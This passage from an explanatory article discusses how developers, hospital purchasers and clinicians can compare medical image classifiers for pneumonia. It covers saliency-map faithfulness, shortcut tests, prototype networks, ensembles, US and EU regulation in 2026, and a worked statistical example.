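A developer who investigates only when the maps disagree could miss a shortcut that both networks share, so markers, borders and treatment devices need testing whether or not the maps disagree. Investigators may also concentrate on the regions the maps highlight and overlook features without a location, such as brightness. The tests also take time that might be better spent collecting data from another hospital.

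Even so, the evidence on shortcuts and clinicians best supports this approach. It lets evaluators reject a network for a demonstrated weakness without assuming that an odd-looking saliency map is a weakness.

### Networks built to show their evidence

A prototype network compares patches of a new image with learned examples called prototypes. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch and records the similarity. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so a user can see which comparisons produced the prediction.

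Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, let users choose among many such networks with nearly equal performance. They start from one trained network, keep its convolutional layers and prototypes fixed, and vary only the weights w that connect prototypes to classes. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

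The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All weights with a loss below a chosen limit therefore form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. To remove a prototype, the software searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If no such point exists, every network in the set gives that prototype a nonzero weight.

A prototype is easier to remove when another provides much the same evidence. Suppose there are two prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and H has ones on its diagonal. If the prototypes respond to much the same patients, so that the other entries of H are 0.9, removing one raises the loss by only 0.095, because the weight of the other can rise to 1.9. If the other entries are 0, removing one raises the loss by 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the user can remove a prototype only in the first case.

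Donnelly and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software flagged the tenth as essential, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They learned that the network depended on a suspicious prototype, but they could not fix this by choosing another network from the set.

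People without specialist training can also make such corrections. In a second test, 31 people removed prototypes that had learned to recognise coloured squares the researchers had added to photographs of birds. They took 34 minutes on average, including two minutes of computation, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

Prototype networks do not avoid the problem entirely. Donnelly and colleagues note that medical prototypes often respond to irrelevant areas, and that other researchers have questioned how interpretable prototypes are. These networks also compare deep features to match patches to prototypes, so two patches can count as similar for reasons a person can't see. The skin network's accuracy may not be impressive either. About two thirds of the images in the original release of its dataset, HAM10000, show ordinary moles, so a program that labeled every image a mole might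 do nearly as well.

Arun and colleagues recommend detection and segmentation networks for locating disease. These networks predict boxes or outlines, which a radiologist can check directly and a developer can measure for errors, but experts have to mark the training images. Even if the outline is accurate, the network may still rely on a shortcut, such as a chest drain.

Arun and colleagues mention another alternative, networks that first calculate familiar features such as shape and texture and then base the diagnosis on them. Such a network can diagnose only as well as its features allow. The developer should compare the accuracy of any of these designs with that of an ordinary CNN, because a clearer explanation may not make up for missed diagnoses.

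### Combining the two networks

A developer does not have to choose one network. Averaging the outputs of both cancels some of their separate errors. In a simple model, each network's scores follow a normal distribution in diseased patients and another in healthy ones, with the same spread. If the networks are equally good and their scores correlate at ρ within each group, averaging multiplies the distance between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, by

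√(2/(1 + ρ))

Two networks, each with an AUC of 0.93, would then have a joint AUC of 0.94 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.96 if ρ is 0.5. The gain depends on how differently the networks score patients, and different saliency maps alone do not guarantee a gain.

An ensemble's output can also have a consistent explanation. Integrated Gradients is linear, so if both networks use the same baseline, the map for their average output is the average of their maps. If one map highlights the left lung and the other the right, the ensemble's map highlights both, which is correct because both networks contribute to the output. Grad-CAM has no such simple rule because the two networks have separate feature maps.

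Averaging two networks' outputs reduces the effect of a shortcut that only one of them uses, but does not remove it. If a marker raises the DenseNet-121's log odds by 2 and leaves the ResNet-50's unchanged, the average log odds still rise by 1. If both networks use the marker, averaging does not help. An ensemble therefore needs the same covering tests as a single network.

### Rules and guidance in late 2026

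Neither US nor EU rules require saliency maps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Its broadest advice on such software is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft from January 2025. The draft's appendices cover usability testing and include an example model card, a short summary of a model for its users. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of an agenda. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

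The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. Elangovan and Ting cite the FDA guidance to support their statement that the agency requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk, but the guidance is about updates, and FDA guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements. Their suggestion that a change control plan should name the saliency method is more defensible.

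The devices on the market also suggest that the FDA has no fixed standard for explanations. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models. Elangovan and Ting cite a later review that found large differences in explainability among cleared devices.

Rules for particular devices focus on performance and safety. On November 30, 2026, the FDA published a final order on software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras. The order's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic interference with other equipment, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). An August discussion paper from the FDA (2026) covers generative AI, not image classifiers.

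The European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, state their accuracy in the instructions, and allow for human oversight. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output. The Act doesn't mention saliency maps, so a developer could use another kind of explanation.

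These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, developers still have to satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

In the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2020), a reporting guideline, Mongan, Moy and Kahn give saliency maps as an example of an explanation method and tell researchers to describe how they validated the method. The checklist also covers testing on external data. A 2019 ethics statement by European and North American radiology societies is more general. Donnelly and colleagues count it among the growing calls for interpretable models.

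Cinà and colleagues suggest that future guidelines require developers who use an explanation technique to justify their choice, without imposing a particular technique. For saliency maps, a good justification would include faithfulness tests on the network the developer wants to sell.

### A worked choice

In this invented example, a developer has trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia. The test set has 2,000 patients, 400 of them with pneumonia. The ResNet-50 has an AUC of 0.931 and the DenseNet-121 has 0.929. On average, only 28% of the pixels in the top 10% of one network's Grad-CAM map are also in the top 10% of the other's, compared with 10% expected by chance. The ResNet-50's maps mostly highlight the lungs, while the DenseNet-121's often highlight an upper corner of the image, where technicians place a marker.

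The developer first checks that the AUCs are close enough to call equal. Each has a standard error of about 0.009. Because both networks scored the same patients, their errors are correlated, which makes the difference more precise. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference is

0.009 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.007

The 95% confidence interval for the AUC difference of 0.002 runs from −0.012 to 0.016. If the developer decided beforehand that differences below 0.02 do not matter, the networks are equivalent on this test. Treating the two AUCs as if they came from different patients would give an interval almost twice as wide, too wide to support that conclusion.

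The next step is to compare the networks' results for individual patients. At the chosen threshold, each network has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, so it misses 60 patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 240 without it. Both networks misclassify the same 200 patients, and each misclassifies 100 others, so their results differ for 200 patients, or 10% of the total. The developer should check whether these patients have something in common, such as being imaged on the same scanner. If most of the errors made only by the DenseNet-121 are in radiographs without a marker, that would already suggest a shortcut.

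The developer then trains four more networks of each architecture. Suppose the maps overlap by 0.44 on average between networks of the same architecture and by 0.28 between networks of different architectures. Architecture then changes the maps beyond what retraining alone does. This result affects how the developer looks for a better network, but it does not show which of the two is better.

The remaining tests could turn out in two ways, although the original AUCs and maps are the same in both.

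| Test | Shortcut found: ResNet-50 | Shortcut found: DenseNet-121 | Tie: ResNet-50 | Tie: DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, original hospital | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUC, corner covered | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUC, new hospital | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| AUC, portable radiographs at new hospital | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Pneumonia rate among new patients with a predicted probability of about 30% | 28% | 18% | 24% | 23% |

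In the first set of findings, occlusion maps also highlight the corner for the DenseNet-121. Its AUC falls when the developer covers the corner but changes little when the developer covers other regions of the same size. The new hospital has 1,500 patients, 300 of them with pneumonia, and the ResNet-50's AUC is higher there, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.03 to 0.07. The developer should choose the ResNet-50 because the DenseNet-121 performs worse without the marker and at the new hospital. The Grad-CAM maps prompted the right test, but they are not the reason to reject the DenseNet-121.

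Before rejecting the architecture, the developer should repeat the covering test on the other four DenseNet-121s. If only one of the five relies on the corner, another may be as good as the ResNet-50. If all five do, the developer could cover the marker in the training images and train the architecture again.

In the second set of findings, the DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps still highlight the corner, but its occlusion maps highlight the lungs. Covering the corner changes neither the network's AUC nor its outputs for individual patients. The highlighted corner was apparently an error in the Grad-CAM maps, so it is no reason to prefer the other network. The developer can choose by speed, cost or ease of maintenance.

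The last row of the table concerns calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability have the disease. The tied networks both overestimate the risk at the new hospital by a similar amount. A developer can often correct this by using local data to convert each output to a lower probability, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Poor calibration is therefore a weaker reason to reject a network than a low AUC at the new hospital.

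When two networks are equally accurate, using both may be better than choosing one. They agree on 1,800 of the 2,000 original patients and are right about 1,600 of those, or 89%, compared with 85% for either network on all patients. The hospital could send the radiographs of the other 200 patients to a second radiologist. But this would not catch the errors on the 200 patients that both networks get wrong.

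When two networks are equally accurate, their saliency maps can matter to the choice if clinicians will see them. Some of the reader studies suggest that misleading highlights in the corner might make clinicians reject correct predictions. The developer could leave out the maps, use a more faithful saliency method, or choose the ResNet-50 if tests with clinicians show that they make better decisions with it.

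Choosing the highest-scoring of many networks also makes its test score overstate its performance. If ten equally good networks have AUC errors like those above, the highest-scoring one will land about 0.008 above the average by luck. The developer should therefore set aside data from patients at one more hospital and use it only for the final estimate.

### What developers, purchasers and clinicians can do

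Developers can run every test in the example because they have the weights, the training data and the means to retrain. They should decide on the AUC margin, the saliency methods and the regions to cover before they see the results. If they plan to show maps to clinicians, they should test those exact maps, and test them again after any update to the network or the saliency method.

Hospital purchasers often can't see a network's architecture or retrain the network, but they can compare two products on their own patients. With 500 past radiographs, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, the confidence interval for the difference between two AUCs near 0.93 would extend about 0.03 to either side. A sample this size is enough to reveal a serious weakness but not a small one. If a product gives only labels, the hospital can compare sensitivity and specificity instead.

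A hospital buying the software can also do simple covering tests without access to the network, provided the vendor allows edited images. It would submit each radiograph with its marker visible and again with it covered, then compare the outputs. It should make sure the software does not store the edited copies in patients' records.

Purchasers should ask vendors for:

- results from hospitals that supplied no training data, separated by scanner and patient group;
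- the name of the saliency method and any evidence that its maps are faithful;
- notice of updates, including those that need no new application to the FDA, so that the hospital can repeat its tests.

A vendor's example heatmaps are much less useful, because the vendor chose them. An architecture's name is not very informative either, since two ResNet-50s can differ in training data and in the features they rely on.

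A clinician with a single patient can't do any of these comparisons. If the map highlights a shoulder, the clinician should check the shoulder for a finding that might matter and then judge the lungs independently. The odd map is only weak evidence against the prediction. In the worked example, 340 of each network's 580 positive predictions are correct, or 59%. Suppose maps highlight a shoulder in 25% of correct positive predictions and 30% of wrong ones. Seeing such a map would lower the probability that the prediction is correct only to

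(340 × 0.25) / (340 × 0.25 + 240 × 0.30) = 54%

A plausible map calls for the same caution, because it would raise the probability only slightly. If the patient's symptoms and the radiograph conflict with the prediction, that conflict is a better reason than the map to order another test or ask a colleague.

Clinicians can still help the hospital by reporting strange maps. Cinà and colleagues point out that individual users can notice problems that affect many patients. One map that highlights a shoulder means little, but if several clinicians report maps that highlight the same corner of the image, the hospital can ask the vendor to test it or cover that corner and run the software again.
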